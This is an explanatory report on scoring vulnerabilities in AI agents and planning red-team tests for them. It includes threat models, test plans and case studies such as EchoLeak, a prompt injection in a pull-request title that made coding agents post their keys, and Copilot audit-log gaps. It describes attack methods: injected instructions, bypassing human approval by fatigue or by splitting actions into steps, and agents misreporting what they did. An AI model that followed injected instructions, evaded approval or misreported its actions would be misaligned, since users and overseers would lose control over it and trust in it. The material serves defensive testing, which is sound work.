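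The classification also applies to a whole system rather than to each flaw, and CERT/CC recommends reviewing it periodically or after major changes. Classifying the whole system saves work, but two flaws in version D would get the same level even if one leaked the whole mailbox and the other misspelled the user's name. A company would still need to answer SSVC's other questions, or use a score, to decide which to fix first.

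### Would two assessors agree?

A scoring scheme is of little use if the result depends on who applies it. Before scoring the 56 attacks, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the three AI systems rate nine ordinary software flaws that already had official ratings. The averaged CVSS answers matched the official rating on every metric for seven of the nine flaws. The averaged SSVC answers matched on every question for only one flaw, although most of the mismatches involved a single answer.

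This is weak evidence that CVSS is easier to apply consistently. The official CVSS ratings may have been in the AI systems' training data. Some SSVC answers, such as whether attackers are using a flaw, also change over time, and the researchers attribute some of the mismatches to this. Jiang and colleagues also measured agreement with published ratings, on a much larger scale. Their method for predicting CVSS ratings from a program's code was 14.4% more accurate than the best alternative they tested. Agreement with published ratings can't show whether two people would rate an AI agent the same way.

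Testing AIVSS would require several people to score the same agents independently. High agreement alone would not be enough, because the uplift hides some disagreements. Suppose one assessor treats the mailbox in version D as part of the vulnerable system, while another treats it as a subsequent system. Their CVSS scores are 7.1 and 6.3, but their AIVSS scores are 8.5 and 8.1, so a disagreement between High and Medium becomes agreement on High. The formula narrows real differences between flaws in the same way.

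## How is red-team testing adapted to access and trust?

Red teams don't have time to try every possible attack, so they choose tests according to what a product can reach and who relies on it. Ordering a chatbot to delete files would reveal very little if it had no tools, but the same order could expose a serious fault in an agent that manages a company's servers.

### Planning from the harm

Microsoft's AI Red Team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) first advise testers to understand what a system can do and where people use it. Impact is the last of five parts in the team's description of an attack, but they recommend starting there when planning tests, because the findings are then more likely to reflect real risks.

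For version C of the mail assistant, which sends email once the user approves, the planning might go like this:

1. Name the harms that matter. The worst might be that a stranger obtains a confidential contract.
2. List the tools, permissions, data and users. The assistant can search the whole mailbox and draft messages, the mail server accepts any recipient, and some users approve dozens of drafts a day.
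3. Choose the actors. One is a stranger who knows an employee's address. Another is the employee, who might cause the same leak by accident.
4. Work backwards from each harm to the possible paths. For the stranger to get the contract by email, the user must approve a message to the stranger's address, and the assistant must have put the contract in it after retrieving the stranger's instructions. The contract could also leave in a link or an image address, with no message at all.
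5. Select tests that show whether each path is open.

Working backwards can save a lot of effort. If the mail server rejects all outside recipients, the testers can set aside every attack that emails the contract to a stranger, even if it would fool the model. They would still have to test the links and images.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) summarizes much of this in one question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

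Testers can also skip attacks that need abilities the model lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, a code that represents data as ordinary letters and digits. A large model may decode the instructions and follow them, but a small one may not understand them, so trying this attack on it would probably waste time. The model's abilities are a much weaker guide to the harm an attack could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a model summarising patient records poses a much greater risk than the same model helping somebody write fiction.

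This advice is based on experience, and the paper doesn't compare it with other ways of planning. It also depends on somebody thinking of the harm in advance. Ahmad and colleagues report that people testing the speech feature of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. Few planners would have listed that, so it makes sense to leave some time for unplanned exploration.

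### Writing down the threat model

A *threat model* states who might cause harm, through what weakness, in which product, with what result. CSET gives two examples from real red-teaming exercises, slightly shortened here:

| | Company assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Read, write and send email, and open private company data | Talk to its users |
| People involved | Attackers who know something about the system | Ordinary users who may know little about law or the risks of AI |
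| Vulnerability | It follows hidden instructions to send company data to attackers | It gives false legal information and advice |
| What could follow | Attackers publish the data or use it against the company | Users act on the advice, and a court may fine them |
| Possible defence | Ignore malicious prompts in email, and flag attackers to support staff | Refuse to give legal advice, and point to reputable sources |

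The defences are the weakest part of the table, because most of them depend on the model behaving well in situations where it might not. A company that uses this table to plan should add limits that hold even when the model fails, such as a list of approved recipients.

One product usually needs several threat models. CSET points out that a tool for tricking a company's assistant into emailing secrets won't fully test the risk that the assistant destroys the company's systems on its own. That could happen while the assistant is serving an honest user, so testers would need to consider different actors and define failure differently.

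### Three test plans for one model

Suppose the same model runs in a public chatbot for legal questions, in version C of the mail assistant and in a coding agent. The test plans below use *marker data*, worthless information that testers can recognise if it turns up in the wrong place.

| | Law chatbot | Mail assistant, version C | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A tenant facing eviction, and a visitor who gets the name of a law wrong | A stranger who knows the user's address, and a hurried employee | A stranger who can file a bug report, and a developer who gives vague instructions |
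| Marker data | An invented law and an invented court case | Fake contracts, each with a unique phrase | A fake password that opens nothing but alerts the testers if anyone tries it |
| Accounts | Two visitors with equal permissions | A trainee, a finance director and an outside mailbox that the testers control | A developer who can only read the code, one who can change it, and the account that publishes it |
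| Failure | The chatbot presents an invented law or a wrong deadline as fact, and people in a study say they would act on it | A phrase reaches the outside mailbox, or any message leaves without approval | The password leaves the test environment, a file outside the project changes, or the agent publishes unreviewed code |
| No need to test | Sending mail, deleting files, instructions hidden in email | Running programs, legal advice | Legal advice, instructions hidden in email |

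The law chatbot has almost no access, so its plan mostly concerns trust. A wrong deadline for challenging an eviction harms a tenant only if the tenant relies on it. The testers use the invented law to check whether the chatbot accepts a visitor's mistake, as ChatGPT did with the misnamed law in the study by Schneiders and colleagues. They use the two visitor accounts to check that neither visitor can see the other's questions.

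For the mail assistant, testers should put a different phrase in each mailbox to show whose mail has leaked. If the trainee's assistant quotes a phrase from the finance director's mailbox, the permissions are wrong even though no outsider took part. Testers should also run the attack on approval both with a tester who approves every draft, to find out what would be sent if the user never checked, and with people who don't know about the attack, to see how often checking helps. The mailbox should also contain the innocent thread about sending figures to the client, to test for leaks without an attacker.

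In a test of the coding agent, the stranger's bug report could ask for the fake password, and the developer could tell the agent to "clean up the old files". The read-only account tests for a confused deputy, since an agent working for someone who may only read the code shouldn't be able to change it.

Testers can safely rely on the last row of the table only if the list of tools is complete. The developers of Semantic Kernel didn't know that their models could call a function for copying files, and a tester who worked from their design would have left it out, so it is better to get the list from the running product. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers keep the attacks they set aside, in case the product or the company's tolerance for risk changes, and that they name in their report every kind of threat they didn't test.

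### Testing permissions without the model

Some of these tests don't need the model. OWASP advises testers to query a product's search index directly, using different users' credentials, and check that each user gets only the documents they may open. If a search with the trainee's credentials returns the board's papers, the product fails, even if the model would decline to show them. Testers can also check tools by sending requests straight to the software that controls them. A restriction that exists only in the system prompt would not block these requests.

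These checks are quick and usually give the same result, whereas an attack on the model may work on one run and fail on the next. But the checks can't show whether a stranger could get the model to make the request, so testers also have to run the whole attack through the finished product. OWASP recommends confirming first that the controls work in normal use. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

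The ordinary software around the model needs testing too. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing product that relied on an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the service contact the company's internal systems. A team that tested only with prompts would have missed this because the flaw was in the component, not the model.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the product's filters on. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing without safeguards can reveal the underlying risk, but that the results may not represent the product people will use. Testing the mail assistant both ways would be worthwhile. A test with the filters on estimates how well the whole product resists attack, and a test with them off shows what an attacker could take after getting past them, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

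### Showing the damage safely

A realistic test gives an agent the same tools and permissions as in normal use, but running the test on real systems could cause the harm the testers want to prevent. *AI Red Teaming Agent*, Microsoft's documentation for an automated testing tool, recommends a "purple environment", a separate copy with resources like those of the real product. For the mail assistant, this could be a test mail server with the same permission rules as the company's own, but with invented employees and fake contracts.

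The copy also needs limits on outside connections. The simplest approach is to block all of them except those to one server, which the testers control and use as a stand-in for the attacker's server. Before the model starts, a tester should try to reach the internet from inside the copy by every available route. Anthropic's tests reached three real organisations because nobody had checked this.

The testers should also agree to stop once the marker phrase arrives at their server, because that proves data can leave and they gain nothing by collecting the rest of the mailbox. When CAISI tested whether an attacker could make an agent run an untrusted program, it gave the agent a container, an isolated environment that stood in for the user's computer.

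To find out what an agent did, testers should compare the state of the systems before and after the test. For version C, they would check the outside mailbox and the sent-messages folder. For the coding agent, they would compare every file and read the record of network requests. The agent's own report is unreliable because the agent may claim to have sent a message it never sent, or say it finished a task without mentioning a leak. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes logs alongside the test agent's replies to prove that the agent had changed account balances.

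A test can also miss harm by checking too early. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises a benchmark that grades only the next tool call a model proposes, because the harmful call may come three steps later or go through a different tool. Snyk sells security products, but the criticism seems right. For example, an agent that saves a contract to a shared folder has not leaked anything yet, and a later step that makes the folder public might look like routine maintenance.

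Searching for the marker can also miss a leak. Microsoft's tool looks for sensitive data by matching patterns, such as the format of an account number. If an agent writes the number out in words, a simple search won't find it. Testers can miss fewer leaks by using several kinds of marker and reading some of the outgoing messages themselves.

Even a good copy differs from the real product. According to Microsoft's documentation as of December 2025, the tool's tests for data leaks and prohibited actions were only in English and limited to a single exchange. Its mock tools could return fake data but couldn't imitate the effects of an action. Microsoft also limited the strength of the attacks because it had no fully locked-down sandbox. A product that passed these tests might still fail if an attacker used another language or built up an attack over a long conversation.

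### Testing whether people believe the output

An attack on version A or the law chatbot can cost somebody money without changing any files. Testers can check what output an ordinary person gets from such a product, whether that output is wrong and whether people would act on it, but each check requires a different method.

Testers can play ordinary users to find out what the product says. Bullwinkel and colleagues played people in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about harming themselves. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most research on AI safety assumes an attacker. For the law chatbot, a tester could play the tenant by leaving out important facts, using the wrong legal terms and asking whether it is safe to ignore the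 landlord's letter.

Judging the answers takes expertise. Microsoft's testers found that AI models can reliably judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team turned to experts. A housing lawyer could tell the testers which of the chatbot's answers are wrong and which mistakes could lead to a tenant losing their home. But lawyers are poor judges of whether a tenant would believe those answers, because they notice mistakes that a tenant would not.

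That requires a study with people like the product's real users. The participants would read a mix of right and wrong answers, without knowing which are which, and decide what to do. As in the studies of medical advice and approval screens, the researchers would count both the wrong answers participants accept and the right ones they reject. Participants should work on invented cases, since someone with a real eviction notice might act on a wrong answer. The researchers should tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

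Such studies need many participants. If 100 participants each see one wrong answer and 40 accept it, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. An 80% chance of detecting that a new warning reduces acceptance from 40% to 30% would take about 350 people in each group. Wrong answers should also be fairly rare, because participants who keep seeing mistakes will start checking more carefully than ordinary users do. This makes each session longer, since a participant might read nine right answers for every wrong one. The need for many participants and long sessions is probably one reason why red teams seldom run such studies.

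Approval needs a similar test. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or approval fatigue can get people to approve an action they would normally refuse. A realistic test of version C would therefore put the dangerous draft after many harmless ones. People in Anthropic's experiment were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session, so a short test with one dangerous request at the beginning would greatly overstate users' caution.

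Some tests that seem to measure trust don't involve users. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes Gray Swan's contest as a test of whether attackers could hijack an agent "without the user ever noticing". But the contest judged this only from the agent's final reply. An attack is harder to notice when the reply mentions nothing suspicious, but some users might still find it by checking their sent mail, and others might miss an attack that the reply openly described.

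*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the field concentrates on flaws in models and neglects how people use them. It recommends that teams ask at the design stage how users might come to rely too much on a product. This is a sensible time to ask, because designers can still change what an approval window shows or have a chatbot quote its sources. But the answers will only be guesses about users, so the team would still need to test the finished product on people.

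### What CSET's survey found

Available red-teaming software does little to help test user trust. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could run tests directly against a model or product and 5 could only assist, for example by writing prompts. Over half of the 18 used an AI model to score the results. None provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

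An AI scorer's errors can considerably distort the measured success rate. Suppose a team runs 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed. The scorer correctly flags 18 of the 20, but also wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 failures (2%). The team would report a success rate of about 3.8% when the true rate is 2%. If people read only the 38 flagged results, they could remove the false alarms but would not find the 2 successes that the scorer missed. To look for missed successes, they would also need to read a sample of the unflagged results.

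A team can still export the records and have experts score them, but the gap in the tools makes this slower and easier to skip, especially for a team with no programmers. CSET notes that such teams have to rely on ready-made interfaces, which may not suit their threat model.

Better support for human scoring would still not measure user trust. A scorer is checking whether the answer is wrong, while a tenant reading the same answer wants help with an eviction. Even careful scores from lawyers therefore don't show how many tenants would miss the deadline. Microsoft lists a related limit of its own tool, whose tests represent attackers but not ordinary use.

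### Benchmarks, frameworks and product profiles

CSET divides testing tools into two broad kinds. A benchmark-style tool comes with its own attacks and scoring. CSET's example is NVIDIA's Garak, which mainly tests for prompt injection. An *evaluation harness* runs tests, but the team has to supply the test data and write code for custom tests. CSET's example is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute.

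A benchmark is useful for comparing models or checking that an update hasn't made one worse. But its attacks and its definition of failure stay the same whatever the product can do. A benchmark with no test for sending email would give versions A and D of the mail assistant the same result.

To adapt the AgentDojo framework, CAISI staff spent several days fixing faults and adding tasks that covered more serious harm, such as sending out all of a user's cloud files. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in the new tasks, a risk that the original tasks couldn't have revealed. Several days is little time for a government institute, but it might be a lot for a small company with one security engineer.

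Some companies now sell automated software that profiles a product before attacking it. Palo Alto Networks tried its own on a financial assistant it had built for research. A standard library of attacks produced a risk score of 11 out of 100. The company then used its profiling software to question the assistant and found that it had four tools, including one for withdrawing money and one for querying the database. Attacks based on this profile raised the score to 71. In one, a request disguised as a film scene got the assistant to move $440,000 between 88 accounts on the fifth attempt.

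These figures are Palo Alto Networks' own claims about one product. The company built the assistant, sells the testing tool and devised the risk score, and it reports no independent check. It attributes the higher score to "persistent adaptive attempts" as well as knowledge of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the profile. The standard library still found real faults, including prompt injections that worked about 20% of the time.

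The basic idea is still convincing, because nobody can test for an unauthorised withdrawal without knowing that the product can withdraw money. But a company testing its own product can usually learn this from its engineers. And the assistant's main fault seems to have been that its tools didn't check whether the user was authorised to make a transfer. Testers could probably have found that by calling the tools directly.

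CAISI's red teamers wrote attacks for simulated office tasks, and the same attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace chat. This suggests that an attacker may be able to write an attack that fools an agent without knowing much about the agent's setting. Testers need to know the setting mainly to choose a goal that would do serious damage there.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes RAMPART, an adaptable framework that lets the engineers who build an agent write tests from their own threat model. Each test examines which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. Because a model can behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require the agent to act safely in, for example, at least 80% of runs. That threshold would be far too low for a serious leak. An agent with a 10% chance of leaking a contract in each run would pass a ten-run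 test about 93% of the time. A team could reasonably accept 80% for a badly worded summary, but should require a much higher rate for an action that nobody can undo.

### What a year of testing agents changed

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its first list of the ways agents fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews and forecasts. The June 2026 update draws on a year of tests against agents in use. Microsoft added seven kinds of failure:

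- *Supply chain compromise.* A tool or plugin from an outside supplier contains instructions in plain language that change the agent's behaviour, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.
- *Goal hijacking.* Instructions that look like part of the task quietly change what the agent is trying to achieve.
- *Trust escalation between agents.* One agent claims permissions that it doesn't have, and another believes it.
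- *Visual attacks.* An agent that operates a computer through its screen obeys text that is too small for a person to read.
- *Session contamination.* Something the agent reads early in a session influences a decision much later.
- *Abuse of MCP and plugins.* A malicious server overrides the instructions of trusted ones, for example.
- *Disclosure of capabilities.* The agent reveals its tools, its memory system or the rules for when it asks for approval.

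Microsoft's testers most consistently exploited an older type of failure, the bypass of human approval. Sometimes they wore the user down with requests. In products where the model controlled whether an approval request appeared, they could get it to skip the request. They also split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. In several tests, an attack that began with outside content led to serious results, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

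A plan for version C should therefore include attempts to send a message without triggering the approval window and attempts to get the user to approve a bad message. Microsoft also recommends that the window base its description of the action on the tool call rather than the agent's summary. Testers can check this by making the agent describe a message to a stranger as a reply to a colleague, then looking at what the window shows the user.

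In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first got the agent to reveal details of its design, often just by asking. A leaked system prompt can be harmless by itself, but an attacker can use it to learn which tool to target. It therefore makes sense for a red team to look for these leaks, even though Microsoft's 2024 severity rules put extracting a system prompt out of scope for a bug bounty.

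Microsoft warns that testing the model alone won't reveal several of these failures, because the failures develop over a whole task. For example, a tester who sends one prompt and grades one reply can't observe session contamination. The update doesn't report how many tests the team ran or how often each attack worked. It is good evidence of what skilled testers could do to these products, but weaker evidence of what real attackers do most often.

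### When to test again

A test result applies to the product as it was on the day of the test. OWASP recommends running the tests at least before deployment and regularly afterwards, and reviewing the choice of attacks as the product's context changes. For the three products in the test plans, these changes would call for new tests:

| Change | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permissions | The mail assistant can now delete messages | The tool's own permission checks, then attacks that try to misuse it |
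| Less supervision | Version C becomes version D | Every attack that had depended on the user's approval |
| New source of data | The mail assistant also searches a shared drive | Who can add documents, and what each user's search returns |
| New memory | The coding agent keeps notes between sessions | Whether one bad instruction affects later work |
| New way of showing answers | The law chatbot starts displaying images | Whether an image address can carry data out |
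| New audience | A chatbot built for lawyers opens to the public | Whether the new users accept wrong answers |

The change of audience is probably the easiest to overlook, because the software may stay the same. A lawyer might treat the chatbot's answer as a starting point for research, while a tenant might treat it as a decision. OWASP tells testers to judge harmful or misleading output according to who the users are and what the company has told them about the product. The company would therefore need to reassess any finding it accepted when only lawyers used the chatbot.

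If the company removes the trainee's access to a document, the search index may still hold an old copy, so OWASP suggests checking that the document no longer appears in the trainee's results.

When a system switches to a new model, testers have reason to reconsider the attacks they left out. For example, if the new model can read base64 and the old one couldn't, attacks encoded in base64 may now work. Microsoft advises RAMPART users to add a safety test in the same code change that gives an agent a new tool or data source, so that nobody has to remember to add it later. Engineers can also turn each fault that a red team finds into a permanent test that runs after every change.

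Users' trust can change even when the system doesn't, so tests run only after updates can miss the change. Majumdar and colleagues recommend continued monitoring, partly because people may change their behaviour as they get used to a system. A user who read every draft from version C in the first week may approve them at a glance after six months without a mistake. A company could check for this by recording how long people take to approve a draft and how often they refuse one. If both figures fall steadily, it should repeat the approval study.

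## Should severity be judged in the model or in the product?

Hundreds of products may run on the same model. When someone finds a way to make that model ignore its instructions, the flaw could get one severity rating for the model or a separate rating for each product. The choice affects who fixes the flaw, how quickly, and whether the people at risk hear about it.

### The case for judging the product

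*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should prioritize products over models. It defines a *model* as a trained neural network, a *product* as an application that uses the model for some purpose, and a *system* as the product together with its users, staff and monitoring. Harm often depends on parts of the system that testing the model alone leaves out. For example, an agent that saves a password in a web browser does no harm on a personal computer, but on a public one it exposes the password to the next user.

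A tester also needs to know what counts as failure. A novelist may want a writing tool to produce a violent scene, but the same scene would be a failure in a maths tutor for children. A product specification, which states what the product should and shouldn't do, settles such cases in advance. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models without regard to where people would use them.

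Specifications also have a weakness, because the company writes them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may profit from a product that is addictive and unhealthy for some users, and such a product could still meet its specification. They therefore advise testers to look for harm outside the specification too. This is sensible, but testers again have to decide for themselves what counts as harm.

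Some security practitioners argue that most serious prompt injection findings are ordinary access-control flaws. Suppose a visitor talks a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for £1. The visitor fooled the model, but the real fault is in the ordering software, which accepted a price from the chatbot instead of looking it up. If the visitor could have sent the same order straight to the software, the flaw would exist without any model.

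This test works well for attacks by a product's own users but less well for indirect injections. In EchoLeak, an outsider with no account could use the employee's permissions only because the model followed instructions in the outsider's email.

Official vulnerability records usually name a product even when a prompt triggers the flaw. For example, CVE-2026-78379 in GCVE concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for agents. A malicious prompt could make one of the tools run code without the required human approval. The recommended fix is to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later, which removes the problem whichever model is used. Users would have no upgrade to install if the record described only the tendency of language models to follow injected instructions.

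### The case for judging the model

Rating a flaw separately in each product can hide how widely it has spread. Suppose a weakness in a model costs each of 1,000 products £2,000 a year, while another flaw costs a single product £500,000. Each of the 1,000 companies could reasonably give the first flaw a low priority. But together they lose £2 million a year, and the model's developer might prevent most of that with one repair.

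SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that worked on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues put an instruction in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's tool then posted its own access key as a public comment. One of the three vendors had published a system card that predicted the weakness.

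The case supports both sides. Similar attacks fooled agents from three companies, so the weakness is clearly not limited to one product. But all three products also gave the agent access to strangers' text, a secret key and a place to post. GitHub's default settings withhold secrets from at least some outsiders' proposals, so the danger also depended on how each project set up the tool.

Most products built on a model don't exist when its developer releases it, so the developer can't wait for them before judging the model. Products also gain access after launch, as Copilot did when it became able to run code and create files, so a rating based on a product's first version can easily be out of date a year later.

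Some outputs can cause harm even if the model has no tools or access to other systems. For example, a person could act on a chatbot's working instructions for a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues accept that one such answer may be more serious than a hundred minor violations. They suggest that when harm builds up over many requests, a company can watch for suspicious users, ban them and repair its safeguards, but that the model has to refuse the first time if one answer could cause a catastrophe.

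This helps explain why laboratories test models before release. Anthropic's hacking exercises and OpenAI's tests without safeguards show what a model could do if a product failed to restrain it. Public institutes have another reason to test models. CAISI found that attacks developed against resistant models often work on less resistant ones, so testing one model can reveal possible weaknesses in products that use another.

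The case is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. There may be no company watching how people use them, and Wang and colleagues note that a little further training is generally enough to break a model's safeguards.

A model's score can depend more on the test than on the model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops would report a failure rate of 100%. If the team also tried 99 that didn't work, it would report 1% for the same model.

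### A weakness that may never go away

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the fault lies in the model but most of the remedy lies in the product. He compares prompt injection with *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection, but attacks still peaked only around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent fix available, as companies add AI to most of their applications.

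David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. He argues that nobody can fully repair a model, whereas the owners of Hardy's compiler could have repaired it. He concludes that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be better off not using a language model for the job.

David C's argument rests on how current models work, and he says only that prompt injection *may* never go away. A new design could prove him wrong, but none has so far. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Attacks succeed less often against newer models, which is consistent with David C's expectation that developers will reduce the risk but not remove it.

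Even if every model has the weakness, attack success rates are still useful for choosing between models. Once a model is chosen, the severity in each product depends mainly on what that model can reach if it is misdirected.

To limit this, David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In version D of the mail assistant, a stranger can email the user but can't search the mailbox or write in the user's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while handling the stranger's email. It could still summarise the email. But it couldn't look up a new customer's order in the user's other mail, so the developer would have to give up that feature or build a narrow exception for it.

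A better model is still useful when access is limited. Version A has no tools to remove, so only a more resistant model or a more careful user can prevent harm from a false total.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) applies the same reasoning to disclosure. It argues that blocking one malicious prompt does little for users, because another will appear, often the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security. This is right about blocked phrases, and David C gives a similar warning about filters that look for them, but it doesn't apply to every repair. If a developer stops an assistant from loading outside images, attackers can't use that route whatever prompt they write.

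### One flaw, two ratings

Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence in one document can make a popular model ignore another document in the same conversation. The developer tests this in its own chatbot, where users have pasted in both documents and can check the answer against them, and rates the flaw Low.

A supplier has built the same model into a hospital system that summarises a patient's records together with letters from outside clinics. One clinic, correcting a billing mistake, writes "please ignore our earlier records." The summary then leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, and a busy doctor reads only the summary. The supplier rates the flaw High even though there is no attacker.

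Both ratings could be right. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem*, make the same point about ordinary software: two organisations with identical information may give a vulnerability different priorities because they use the software differently. The danger is that the hospital sees only the developer's rating. The work could be divided like this:

| Party | What it should rate | What it can repair | What it needs to know |
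|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How easily the flaw occurs, and in which versions | The model and its filters | How suppliers use the model, and the worst result they have found |
| Supplier | The harm the flaw can do in its product | The product's permissions, checks and screens | How to reproduce the flaw, and when the developer changes the model |
| Hospital | The danger to its own patients | Its procedures, and any records already affected | Which summaries may be wrong, and since when |

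The supplier should set the rating that the hospital relies on, because the developer may not know that a hospital uses its model. The supplier can probably also act first. It could have ordinary software copy every allergy from the record to the top of the screen, where the model can't leave it out. Retraining the model would probably take longer, but it would protect other suppliers' customers too.

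The developer should tell every supplier about the flaw, even though it considers the flaw minor. The developer may be the only one who knows all the suppliers, and a supplier that doesn't know about the flaw can't discover that the flaw deserves a higher rating. Each supplier should then tell its hospitals. The researcher should give them time to act before publishing the details, and needs to know whom to contact besides the developer.

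Ordinary software already has a partial way to do this. Mandl and Mandl describe the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a standard format in which a supplier states whether a known flaw affects its product and why. For example, a supplier might state that its product contains a faulty component but cannot run the faulty part. A supplier whose product gives the model only one document at a time could make a similar statement about the flaw in the hospital example.

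For this to work, everyone has to know which model is in which product. This is already hard with ordinary software. Mandl and Mandl show that one component can have three different names in three places, and that suppliers sometimes repair an old version without giving it a new number. A model that runs on its developer's servers could cause the same problem. If the developer changes the model or its filters without changing the name, the product's supplier can't tell whether its last test still applies.

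### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft and an outside researcher disagreed about whether customers needed to be told about a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can keep an *audit log*, a record of who opened which files. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the usual log entry. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he says a user could cause this on purpose, but that it could also happen by chance, which is how he found it.

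Microsoft rated the flaw Important and fixed it on its own servers by mid-August. It declined to assign a CVE number. It first explained that it assigns them when a fix requires customers to do something, and later that the flaw was not Critical. It also told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft's position has some logic. Companies use CVE numbers largely to find out what they have to update, and here they had nothing to update. The flaw also didn't give anyone new access to files, since Copilot opens only files the user already has permission to view. Korman himself accepts that the refusal followed Microsoft's policy.

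He objects to the policy. The repair doesn't restore the missing log entries, so a company may need to judge its own risk even if it has nothing to install. An employee might have gone through the company's confidential files before leaving for a competitor. A hospital might rely on the log to meet its duties under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Neither the company nor the hospital would know that the log was incomplete.

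Korman has the better argument on informing customers. Microsoft couldn't know what each customer used its log for, so it was badly placed to decide that none of them needed to act. A plain notice would have been enough, with or without a CVE number. The size of the problem is less certain. Korman writes that a Copilot customer's log is "probably wrong" but gives no figures, and his company was developing a feature that used the log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as information missing from audit events for files stored in SharePoint.

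Microsoft also had an earlier warning about the logging errors. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury described them at a security conference in August 2024, a year before Microsoft fixed them.

The dispute came from using one rating to decide both how fast to repair a flaw and whether to tell customers. The urgency of a repair depends on what an attacker could do next, but the decision to tell customers also depends on what may already have happened. A low rating wasn't the cause, since Important is Microsoft's second-highest level.

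Microsoft sometimes assigns CVE numbers to flaws it rates Important. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists one, CVE-2026-26133, a prompt injection that could disclose information, with a CVSS score of 7.1. Either Microsoft has changed its policy of withholding CVE numbers from such flaws or it makes exceptions.

A similar logging fault shows why customers may want to check for themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of administrative events, including changes to how an agent is shared. Microsoft rated this flaw Important too, and fixed it by October 2025. But in March 2026, two of the four were again sometimes missing from the log.

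### Who should repair a shared component?

A 2026 dispute over MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, raises the same question of responsibility, though it concerns shared software rather than a model. Software that uses MCP can start programs on the computer where it runs. If a product uses an outsider's text in that step without checking it, the outsider may be able to run commands.

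OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says that one design choice in the official MCP software led to more than ten CVEs rated High or Critical, and that OX ran commands on six live platforms. OX wants the software to start only approved programs, which would protect every product that adopted the new version. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour is intended and secure by default, and that each developer is responsible for checking what goes into the software.

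Anthropic's reply amounts to judging severity in the product. The function does no harm until somebody connects it to untrusted text, and a list of approved programs might stop legitimate products from working. But when so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than telling each of them to be careful. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation the previous December, which makes it less clear who should decide.

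The security company OX gives a figure of up to 200,000 servers but says about 7,000 are exposed, and neither number counts actual victims. Severity also varied by product. OX found five coding tools vulnerable, but only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. One repair to the shared software might have helped all five, but Windsurf's users needed it most urgently.

### What remains in dispute

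The two positions are mostly compatible. A developer can publish how often attacks succeed against its model and which versions have a flaw, while each supplier rates the harm in its own product. Wang and colleagues want more attention for products, but they still recommend testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another. David C wants developers to make injections harder and to limit what an injection can do.

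People disagree about whether a fault that nobody can fully repair is a vulnerability. According to TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed its system prompt. Microsoft replied that the problems didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. That reply is reasonable if the system prompt contains nothing that matters, but a company that builds on such a product still needs to know that outsiders can read its instructions.

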